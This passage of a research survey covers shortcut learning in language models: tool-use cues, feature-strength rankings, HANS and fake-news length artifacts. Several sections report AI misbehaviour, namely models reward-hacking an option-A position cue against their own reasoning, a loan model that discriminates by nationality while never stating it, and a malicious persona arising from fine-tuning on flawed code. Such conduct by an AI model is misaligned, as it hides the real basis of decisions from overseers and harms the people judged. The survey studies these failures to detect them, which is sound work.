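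Yang and colleagues swapped the cues between the two halves to separate this from the meaning of the cues. Search cues in mathematical questions still had no clear effect on Python use. Programming cues in factual questions raised the search rate on mathematics by at most 3.5 points. They conclude that an agent has to become competent with a tool before a cue can trigger its use, and that the link is stronger if the cue's meaning fits the tool.

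A comparison of two tags, "REFERENCE" and "CODE", gives the clearest evidence that a tag's meaning matters. Each is a single bracketed word that appeared in every factual question of its run, so the two should be about equally easy to detect. "REFERENCE" raised the search rate by 7.7 points on DeepMath and 20.1 on GSM8K, while "CODE" raised it by 0.1 and 0.0. The agent's pretraining probably explains this difference. Extractability, which predicted much of what happened in the simpler tasks, can hardly explain it. But training lasted only 30 steps, and the agent might have learned to link "CODE" to search as well in a longer run.

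The claim about competence rests on one task that the agent learned and one that it did not, and the two tasks differ in many other ways. Easier math questions on which Python clearly helps would test the claim better.

The cue's effect also depended on the strength of the correlation. Among questions with the answer-tag instruction, Yang and colleagues varied the share that were factual. On DeepMath, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 points when the share was 100 percent, 12.1 at 90 percent and 11.7 at 80 percent, but by 0.0 at 70 percent. They describe this as a threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because they ran each setting with only one seed. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares planted correlations of 10 and 90 percent under three other training methods and finds that performance often, but not always, gets worse.

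#### Penalising unnecessary tool calls

The remedy was an additional reward signal for each tool call. A second language model received the question and the call and judged whether a competent model could have answered without the call. If so, the agent lost half a point, while a correct answer earned one point. The search rate on mathematical questions then dropped to at most 0.3 percent, with or without the cue, and accuracy on them did not fall.

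Unlike most of the debiasing methods in the previous section, this one doesn't require anyone to know the cue, but it does require a judge that can identify when a tool is necessary. Identifying this is easy here because almost no mathematical question needs a web search, so the agent could satisfy the judge by never searching on mathematics. The results don't show whether the method would work when only some questions of the same kind need a search. The reported accuracies also cover only mathematics, not the factual questions where searching is useful.

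### Ranking features by strength

If pretrained models favour some features over others, researchers may be able to measure these preferences in advance. In an informal 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to classify passages in which two features always occurred together. In one case, every passage was either Spanish code or English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, the model classified passages by language rather than by whether they were code.

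They repeated this with 37 features, including writing in capital letters, giving harmful advice and lying. Of the 666 possible pairs, 663 gave usable datasets. For each held-out passage, they computed the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability for the label that feature A suggests. The average over the two held-out combinations gives a margin D(A, B), which is positive if the model follows A and negative if it follows B. They then looked for one number s per feature, its *strength*, such that

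D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B)

for all pairs, and found the best values by least squares. Chess ratings work in a similar way. If language beats code by 8 and code beats lying by 3 (invented figures), language should beat lying by about 11.

The researchers tested the predictions by leaving out one pair at a time, recalculating the strengths from the other pairs and predicting the missing result. They predicted the winner correctly for 92.4 percent of pairs, and the predictions explained 74 percent of the variation in the margins. Each feature in the omitted pair still appeared in about 35 other pairs, so the test shows that strengths predict new pairings of features that have already been measured, not that anyone could predict a new feature's strength without training models on it.

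The strongest features included the language of the passage and "leetspeak", in which digits replace letters. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies may therefore learn some stronger feature that the lies in its training set happen to share.

A single number per feature can't fully predict what a model will learn. The model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features had similar strengths, about 40 percent of the training runs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label.

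In this experiment, the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the data, a distinction Jha and colleagues could not settle. The researchers also trained the model on three of the four combinations, as in the partial-exposure condition of Dasgupta and colleagues. The model then classified the fourth combination by the intended feature in 69 percent of cases, but it failed systematically when the shortcut was stronger by more than about 12.7. This fits the earlier calculation for film reviews, where a preference for one feature accounted for much of the poor result after partial exposure.

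All these numbers are provisional. A person designed the experiments, but an automated research system carried out most of the work, and the researchers did not review its code in detail. They checked the designs and baselines, and confirmed that the code reproduced some of the main numbers. They worry most about the passages, which another language model wrote. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but are about 80 percent confident in the overall picture. They also found the automated system of little help, because it often misunderstood instructions and contributed no interesting ideas.

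#### Naming a feature in the training prompt

Researchers can also counter a shortcut by giving a pretrained model instructions, which was not possible with the LSTMs. When the prompt told the model to classify by the weaker feature, fine-tuning usually shifted the model towards that feature. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) names the shortcut instead. The study fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on reviews with the same link between "ambiance" and sentiment that Africa and Mani used, and told the model during training to rely on that link. The test then reversed the link and omitted the instruction. Training with the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the planted correlation. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to use the shortcut only when told to. Both approaches require someone to know at least one of the competing features.

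### Whether a model mentions the cue it uses

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text revealed the shortcut, people could find it without building a special test set.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) examined this with four-option multiple-choice math problems. They trained ten models with GRPO on 1,266 problems, once with the correct answer always at option A and once with the options shuffled. The reward depended on the chosen option and the format, but not on the reasoning. The test had 135 new problems with shuffled options, so a model that always chose A would score about 25 percent.

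Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 percent of the time and scored about 26 percent, compared with about 67 percent after training on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters largely kept their accuracy. One possible reason is that if a model already solves a problem on every attempt, all its attempts get the same reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. This can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.1-8B was also fairly good at the problems.

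Mishra and colleagues then measured how often a model's reasoning reached the correct answer but the model chose the wrong option. They checked the reasoning by comparing its last number with the correct answer and, separately, by asking another language model to judge it. Each cell shows this rate after training on shuffled options, then after training with the correct answer always at A.

| Model | Last number correct, option wrong | Judge finds reasoning correct, option wrong |
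|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% → 28.6% | 11.4% → 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% → 19.3% | 5.7% → 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% → 1.7% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% → 15.6% | 2.2% → 29.1% |

In the first, second and fourth rows, the models could often still solve the problem but chose A anyway. Their reasoning then contradicted their answer, which showed that something was wrong. It is less clear how often this happened, because the two measures differ by a factor of more than three for Qwen2.5-3B. The judge's figures are uninformative for the smallest models. For Gemma3-1B, the judge reported such contradictions in 31 percent of answers after training on shuffled options and in 27 percent after training on biased ones.

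The model also favored A on other subjects. On 50 questions about biology, logic and other topics, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77 percent of the time after biased training and 27 percent after training on shuffled options. When another 200 steps with shuffled options followed the biased training, two of the three runs still chose A about 84 percent of the time.

#### Loan decisions without a stated reason

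A separate experiment used a cue that the model could have named in its reasoning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject loan applications, and rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. After about 150 training steps, its decisions followed nationality in 99.5 percent of 2,000 new cases, but it never gave nationality as a factor in its reasoning. It used the word "Canadian" or "American" in 43.9 percent of responses, nearly the same as before training, mostly when summarising the application.

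The reasoning still changed with nationality. For a Canadian whose expenses exceeded their income by $1,090, the model described the deficit as minor. For an American with the same finances, it described a high risk of default. The researchers also took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, changed the nationality in the application, and had the model decide again with the same reasoning. About 85 percent of the decisions stayed the same, so nationality influenced the decisions mostly through the text of the reasoning.

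One reader objected that this was a chat model that training had not turned into a reasoning model, and that a model that had learned to reason its way to better answers might have been more open about the cue. The researchers agreed that the task did not require reasoning and thought that a reasoning model might behave differently for some cues, but they expected the same result for nationality and gender. Another objection was that the reasoning often ends with a conclusion the model can copy, and that the decision's dependence on the reasoning might disappear with longer training. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning and let the model rewrite it, only about 37 percent of decisions stayed the same.

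The objection about chat models has some support. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) reports that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mention biasing cues much more often than other models, while reasoning models trained only on worked examples show no such advantage. But the cues in that work were mostly in the prompt, such as asterisks next to certain answers, whereas the loan model had learned its rule from rewards. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) suggests that artificial cues are easier for models to mention because they are explicit signals, while natural biases are more deeply embedded in what the models have learned. It found that one reasoning model was biased towards female applicants but rarely mentioned this bias. The rates of mention it reports are low partly because its method first discards the influences that a model does mention,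 which removed 104 of 107 influences for an ordinary chat model.

A model may also be unable to describe what it has learned. In *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, models learned to play an unfamiliar grid game successfully through reinforcement learning, but could not state its rules when asked. This inability can't explain the loan result by itself, since "approve Canadians" is a very simple rule. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose fine-tuning models to acknowledge the influence of cues before reinforcement learning starts. The loan experiment suggests that the order might matter because training can't reinforce mentions of nationality if the model never produces any.

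### Shortcuts that come from pretraining

In the number task, few properties of a sequence could predict its label, and the experimenter can check most of them. With a pretrained model, listing the data's properties is not enough, because the model may combine them into a feature that nobody thought of. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses a well-known case in which models fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to this analysis, every training example showed flawed code and also suggested a malicious author. "Write flawed code" and "act like a malicious person" therefore fitted the data equally well, and fine-tuning made the malicious persona more likely on every prompt. The broader change did not occur when the examples presented the flawed code as teaching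 material.

Nobody had planted the persona, and a network trained from scratch on the same code could hardly have learned it. The experimenter's rule still determines the correct label for each input, but it no longer helps much in listing what else the model might be following. A conflict test therefore supports a narrower conclusion. Adding the cue to otherwise identical questions shows whether it affects the model's behaviour, whatever other features the model uses. But even if the cue has no effect, the model may be following something other than the true rule.

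Pretraining also makes it harder to tell where a preference comes from. Comparing LSTMs and transformers trained from scratch on the same data can reveal a design's inductive bias. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 differ in both design and pretraining data, so either could explain why the option-A training affected them differently. The models may also have seen some of the questions before. Mishra and colleagues took their problems from GSM8K, and Yang and colleagues used it as a test set. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a model might recall an answer instead of working it out or following the cue.

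Swapping the cues, as Yang and colleagues did, partly solves the problem because it shows how much of an effect depends on the model's existing associations with each cue. Adding a meaningless string as a cue would also help, since it has no prior link to either tool. In the ranking experiment, though, even random character strings had their own strengths as cues, and fine-tuned models relied on them more than their effect on the models' internal activity would suggest.

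## What the tests can and cannot show about real data

Researchers who plant a bias decide how often the cue appears with the label, how easy the cue is to detect, and what else the inputs contain. If they change one of these and the results change, they usually know why. But the results come from designed data, while real data have many overlapping cues, some wrong labels and no written rule.

### What a planted bias can show

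A single experiment can show that ordinary training does not always find the true rule, even when the data determine it. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task, only the true rule fitted every training example, yet the network still followed the cue at a point when it would have learned the rule if the cue had been absent.

Planted biases can also show that changing one factor changes the failure. Qin and colleagues changed only the copying examples, so they could attribute the rule their transformers learned to those examples. Lovering and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to a single factor because raising the counterexample rate also changed the balance of labels.

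Finally, a test can show that a remedy or a detection method fails even on a task where the researchers know the answer. Ravichander and colleagues could see models shift their reliance to a second cue because they had planted both cues. In the loan experiment, anyone who read only the stated reasons would have missed the role of nationality. A success in these tests is less informative than a failure, because a planted token is usually easier to isolate than a real cue.

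### Shared words in a real dataset

The same problem occurs naturally in MultiNLI, the language inference dataset on which Lovering and colleagues modelled their number task. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the training pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The first sentence entailed the second in 2,158 of these pairs and did not in 261, so the shortcut "shared words mean entailment" was right 89 percent of the time.

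HANS tests the rule on 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the rest. Because the templates fix the sentence structure, the correct label is known, as in a synthetic task. The table shows BERT's results on the five templates where one sentence reuses words from the other in any order and the rule gives the wrong answer.

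| First sentence | Second sentence (not entailed) | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
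| The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents advised the tourists. | 39% |

On the five matching templates where shared words gave the right answer, BERT scored between 77 and 100 percent. The result resembles a failed cue-conflict test in the number task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training set, enlarging it by about 8 percent, most models did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples barely changed, from 84.1 to 84.4 percent.

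The number task had far more counterexamples than MultiNLI does. When the 2 was about as reliable as shared words, it occurred in half of the sequences, and 10,000 of the 200,000 sequences, or 5 percent, contradicted it. In MultiNLI, pairs with complete overlap make up 0.6 percent of the 392,702 training examples. The 261 contradicting pairs are 0.07 percent of the data, below the lowest nonzero rate that Lovering and colleagues tested. Of those 261 pairs, 133 have a negation in the first sentence only, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A model can get these right by learning a second shortcut about negation while still using the first for everything else.

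BERT's errors also don't match a single simple rule. A model that judged only by shared words would score 0 percent on every row of the table. In the number task, we can list the rules that fit the training data and calculate each rule's score, but nobody can do this for MultiNLI.

The labels are also less certain, because they depend on a person's reading of a sentence rather than on a formula. Crowd workers agreed with the HANS labels only 76 percent of the time, while linguists agreed 97 percent. The crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the shared words were misleading, so they, unlike the models, were probably not using the shortcut.

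### What a planted bias cannot show

Planted biases cannot show how common shortcuts are in practice, because the experimenters set the strength of the correlation and usually choose one that produces interesting results. Estimating how common shortcuts are would require sampling real tasks and measuring their cues, and the number task suggests that this would be hard. Even the most studied cue in MultiNLI looks strong among the pairs that contain it (89 percent) but negligible among all pairs (0.6 percent).

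Wrong labels in real data make the measurement harder. In a synthetic task, every counterexample is real evidence against the cue. Suppose that in a real dataset with two labels, a cue always gives the right answer but 5 percent of the labels are wrong at random. The cue will then seem to fail in 5 percent of the examples that contain it. A learner would be right to ignore these apparent failures, but doing so would be a mistake if they were real.

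A planted bias also can't establish that a particular real failure has the same cause, because several causes can produce the same errors. The number task makes it plausible that BERT fails on HANS because counterexamples are rare and shared words are easy to detect. But the architecture seems to matter as well as the data. McCoy and colleagues tested SPINN, which combines words along a grammatical tree, and an LSTM-based model trained on the same data. On pairs such as "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" and "The athletes saw the author", SPINN scored 20 percent and the LSTM-based model scored 3 percent. The retraining experiment is better evidence about the cause than any toy task, because it changed the real training set.

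Rankings of architectures may not hold after pre-training either. BERT did better on HANS than the other three models, but it was also the only one pre-trained on a large body of text, and McCoy and colleagues say that this could explain its lead. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compares BERT with RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design but more pre-training. After ordinary training on MultiNLI, BERT scored about 52 percent on HANS and RoBERTa 74 percent. On a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, BERT did better, with 59 percent accuracy on the worst group of comments about a particular identity, compared with 56 percent for RoBERTa.

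If the ranking of two models with such similar designs can reverse, we can infer little about pre-trained models from a ranking of LSTMs and transformers trained from scratch. Relations between factors may carry over better. For example, Lovering and colleagues found the link between extractability and counterexamples in both LSTMs and pre-trained transformers.

### Which correlations in language are spurious?

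The number task has one spurious feature because its author wrote only one other feature into the rule. For language, researchers disagree about the definition itself. Gardner and colleagues define a *competency problem* as one in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two equally common labels, this means

p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ.

"Competency Problems" calls every correlation between a single feature, usually a word, and a label an artifact, because a word's contribution depends on its context. In a film review, for example, "amazing" may be negated or sarcastic. A model that uses the word alone has learned how common such contexts are, which can change from one source to another.

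They also provide a statistical test. If a word occurs n times and goes with a label in a share p̂ of those cases, they calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p₀ is the share expected without a correlation. In SNLI, which has three labels and a vocabulary of 28,000 words, they require z to be about 5 after correcting for the number of words tested. A word that occurs 100 times then has to go with one label in 57 percent of cases to count as an artifact, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36 percent is enough. The words with the strongest evidence include "for", "to" and "there", which few people would think of as shortcuts.

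Gardner and colleagues tested whether models respond to such words. They gave each model a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. For an SNLI model, the average probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher with words that had a high z for that label than with words that had a low z. This suggests the model is somewhat sensitive to these words, but an empty sentence is so unusual that the result may not describe how the model handles ordinary pairs.

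Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all these correlations alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers might also dislike pizza, but they probably wouldn't use "amazing" as criticism. He calls a label *counterfactually invariant* to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label, and argues for removing the label's correlations with such features.

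He works this out with a small grammar whose sentences have three parts. The sentiment depends only on the last two.

| Part of the sentence | When it correlates with the sentiment | Does changing it change the sentiment? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject ("the pizza") | Reviewers like some subjects more than others | No |
| Verb ("was" or "wasn't") | Positive and negative sentences use negation at different rates | Yes |
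| Adjective ("delicious") | Negation rates in the two classes don't add up to exactly 100 percent | Yes |

Suppose that positive and negative sentences are equally common and writers use negation in 10 percent of each. "Delicious" and similar adjectives then appear in positive sentences 90 percent of the time. The verb and the adjective would both be uninformative only if writers used negation in exactly half of the sentences in each class, which is unlikely in any natural source of reviews. A larger grammar would require even more such coincidences. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word will correlate with the label, so correlation alone can't identify the cases that matter.

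In the balanced case, the sentiment is the XOR of the verb and the adjective, so neither predicts it alone, but changing either one reverses it. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed this kind of task, and Gardner and colleagues want this kind of data for testing whether a model can combine words. "Contains a 1" violates Gardner and colleagues' criterion even though it is the whole rule. They would presumably reply that it isn't a language-understanding problem.

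For both criteria, someone has to judge, from outside the data, which features count as simple or which changes leave the label unchanged. For example, Eisenstein says that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors are in the film. He also admits that neither criterion explains a common complaint about language inference, that models treat negation as a sign of contradiction. Adding "not" to a sentence can turn an entailment into a contradiction, just as it can reverse the sentiment of a review.

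*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that have no effect on the label from features on which the label partly depends, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. A model should ignore the first kind, but it would misread many sentences if it ignored negation, which is of the second kind. Negation is a shortcut because its correlation with the label can disappear in other data. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation words correlate with contradiction in crowdsourced training data but not in text written under more natural conditions.

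The causal criterion is better than Gardner and colleagues' for deciding whether a working classifier has a fault, because under theirs almost every useful word would count as an artifact. Success against the 2 in the number task shows only that a remedy can remove a feature that does not affect the label.

### When a spurious feature is worth keeping

In a synthetic task, the input contains everything the true rule needs, so a model can reach 100 percent without the cue. Real inputs often lack part of what determines the outcome, and a feature that isn't a cause may make up for some of the missing information. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, analyse when this helps. In their main example, two causes c₁ and c₂ determine the outcome y, but the model can observe only c₂ and a third variable x:

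y = c₁ + c₂ + noise

x = c₁ − c₂ + noise.

All the causes and noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Changing x would not change y, so x is not a cause of y, but it carries information about the missing c₁. A model that uses only c₂ predicts c₂. The best linear model that also uses x predicts (3c₂ + x)/2. The next table gives the average squared errors of these two fixed models, calculated from the equations.

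| Test data | Uses c₂ only | Uses c₂ and x |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of the missing cause c₁ rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Extra noise with variance 4 in x | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Dropping x lowers accuracy when nothing changes, and lowers it much more when the missing cause shifts, because x shifts with it. Keeping x does harm only when its link to c₁ becomes noisy enough, which in this example means extra noise with a variance above 2. Whether the model should use x therefore depends on the shift.

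Zuo and Wang propose choosing the features separately for each new source of data. Their method learns from several training sources how the input distribution relates to the errors of models that use different features. At test time it needs only unlabelled inputs. In the example, extra noise in x raises its variance relative to that of c₂, which is a sign that the model should drop x. The method predicted better than fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, although the gain on census income data was small. Zuo and Wang also prove that this approach can't always work, because some harmful shifts look the same as harmless ones in the unlabelled inputs.

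Their theory covers linear models of measured quantities, so it gives no figure for text, but it does show why a planted-cue test can be too strict as a guide to practice. In such a test, any reliance on the cue counts as a fault because the designer has made the cue useless once the true feature is available. In real data, however, a laboratory measurement that stands in for a patient's unobserved condition may be worth using until the way of measuring it changes.

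### Looking for shortcuts without a known rule

When nobody wrote the rule behind the data, someone has to think of possible shortcuts before testing for them. Ravuru and Srivastava use a language model to read unlabelled training examples and propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input. On MultiNLI, removing duplicates and faulty code reduced 625 proposals to 172. Statistical tests on one part of the data, repeated on another, then helped select ten patterns that were associated with a particular label.

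A pattern can correlate with a label in the data without the classifier using it. Ravuru and Srivastava next check whether the classifier chooses the associated label too often when the pattern is present but a different label is correct, which is in effect a conflict test made from natural examples. They then have a language model edit inputs to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, and a second language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, they count the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

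By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Three of the patterns that both models used were forms of word overlap. When the two sentences shared more than half of the shorter one's words, the label was entailment in 54 percent of cases, compared with the one third expected by chance. Partial overlap therefore also predicts entailment, and the pairs with complete overlap that McCoy and colleagues counted are the extreme case.

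The pattern with the strongest correlation has "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. It failed the final test on both models, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as evidence that a strong correlation need not affect a model. But the average drop they report for this pattern, 7.4 percentage points, is larger than the drops for two patterns that BERT did use. The pattern occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to reach significance.

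#### Checking the finds

Ravuru and Srivastava validate the method in several ways, but none of their main checks uses a planted cue. The method rediscovered word overlap and negation, which earlier research had found in models trained on MultiNLI. This is encouraging, though a language model may have been trained on that research. They also inspected 100 edits by hand and found that 94 preserved the correct label.

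The negative control used film reviews, where the selected patterns were words such as "awesome" and "stupid". The method found no shortcuts among the 13 patterns it could test. This shows that editing a text doesn't automatically lower the classifier's confidence, but it doesn't rule out that the classifier relied on these words, because an edit that preserves the sentiment can replace "awesome" with another word of praise.

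The ten patterns for toxic comments included religious, racial and sexual identities, which should not make a comment toxic. They also included insults such as "idiot", and removing these had the largest effect. Insults are part of what people mean by toxicity, so calling them spurious requires the kind of judgement that Eisenstein describes.

Researchers could measure what the method misses by planting cues of different strengths and kinds, then counting how many it finds. The closest existing figure comes from the toxic comments, where the method recovered six of eight identities that people had annotated in advance and missed "male" and "female". Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it can't find shortcuts based on topic or style if no simple piece of code can express them. Their edits can also change several patterns at once, so the measured effect of one pattern may be too large.

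#### Article length in fake-news data

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) starts from a suspicious difference in length between the fake and real articles in Ax-to-Grind, an Urdu dataset. The fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35. A multilingual transformer trained on this dataset did well on new articles from it, with an F1 score of 0.929 (a measure out of 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms). On a second dataset, where both kinds average 160 to 170 words, the model labelled 99.7 percent of articles as fake and was right half of the time. A model trained on the second dataset did much better when tested on Ax-to-Grind, with an F1 of 0.771.

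Haroon concludes that the first model had learned to treat long articles as fake. He checks this by comparing article lengths in each class, testing transfer in both directions and looking at which labels the model predicts. All three results fit this explanation, but the collections also differ in their sources and topics. The first is mostly about politics, while the second has more sport and entertainment.

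His most direct check was to cut all the articles in the first collection to 50 words and train again. The F1 score on that collection fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. This shows that a model can do nearly as well with much less information about length, so it leaves open whether the original model used length. Haroon didn't test the new model on the second collection, which would have shown whether shorter training articles prevent the collapse. (The F1 of 0.005 that he reports for the collapse can't be the average over both classes, which would be about 0.34 given these predictions.)

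He extends the explanation to English fake news, where it is less convincing. The articles in one training collection average 1,127 tokens, but the model reads only the first 256, so its input could have reflected little of the difference in length between long fake articles and somewhat shorter real ones.

Nobody planted a cue as a check here either, although length is easy to manipulate, as Baillargeon and colleagues showed with product reviews. One experiment would be to cut the articles in the second Urdu collection to 35 words and give them to the original model. If the model relies on length, it should switch to calling most of them real. Another would be to select articles from the second collection so that the fake ones are three times as long as the real ones, train a new model on them and see whether it collapses in the same way. The second experiment would test whether a length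 gap can cause such a collapse, and the first would test whether it did so in Haroon's model.
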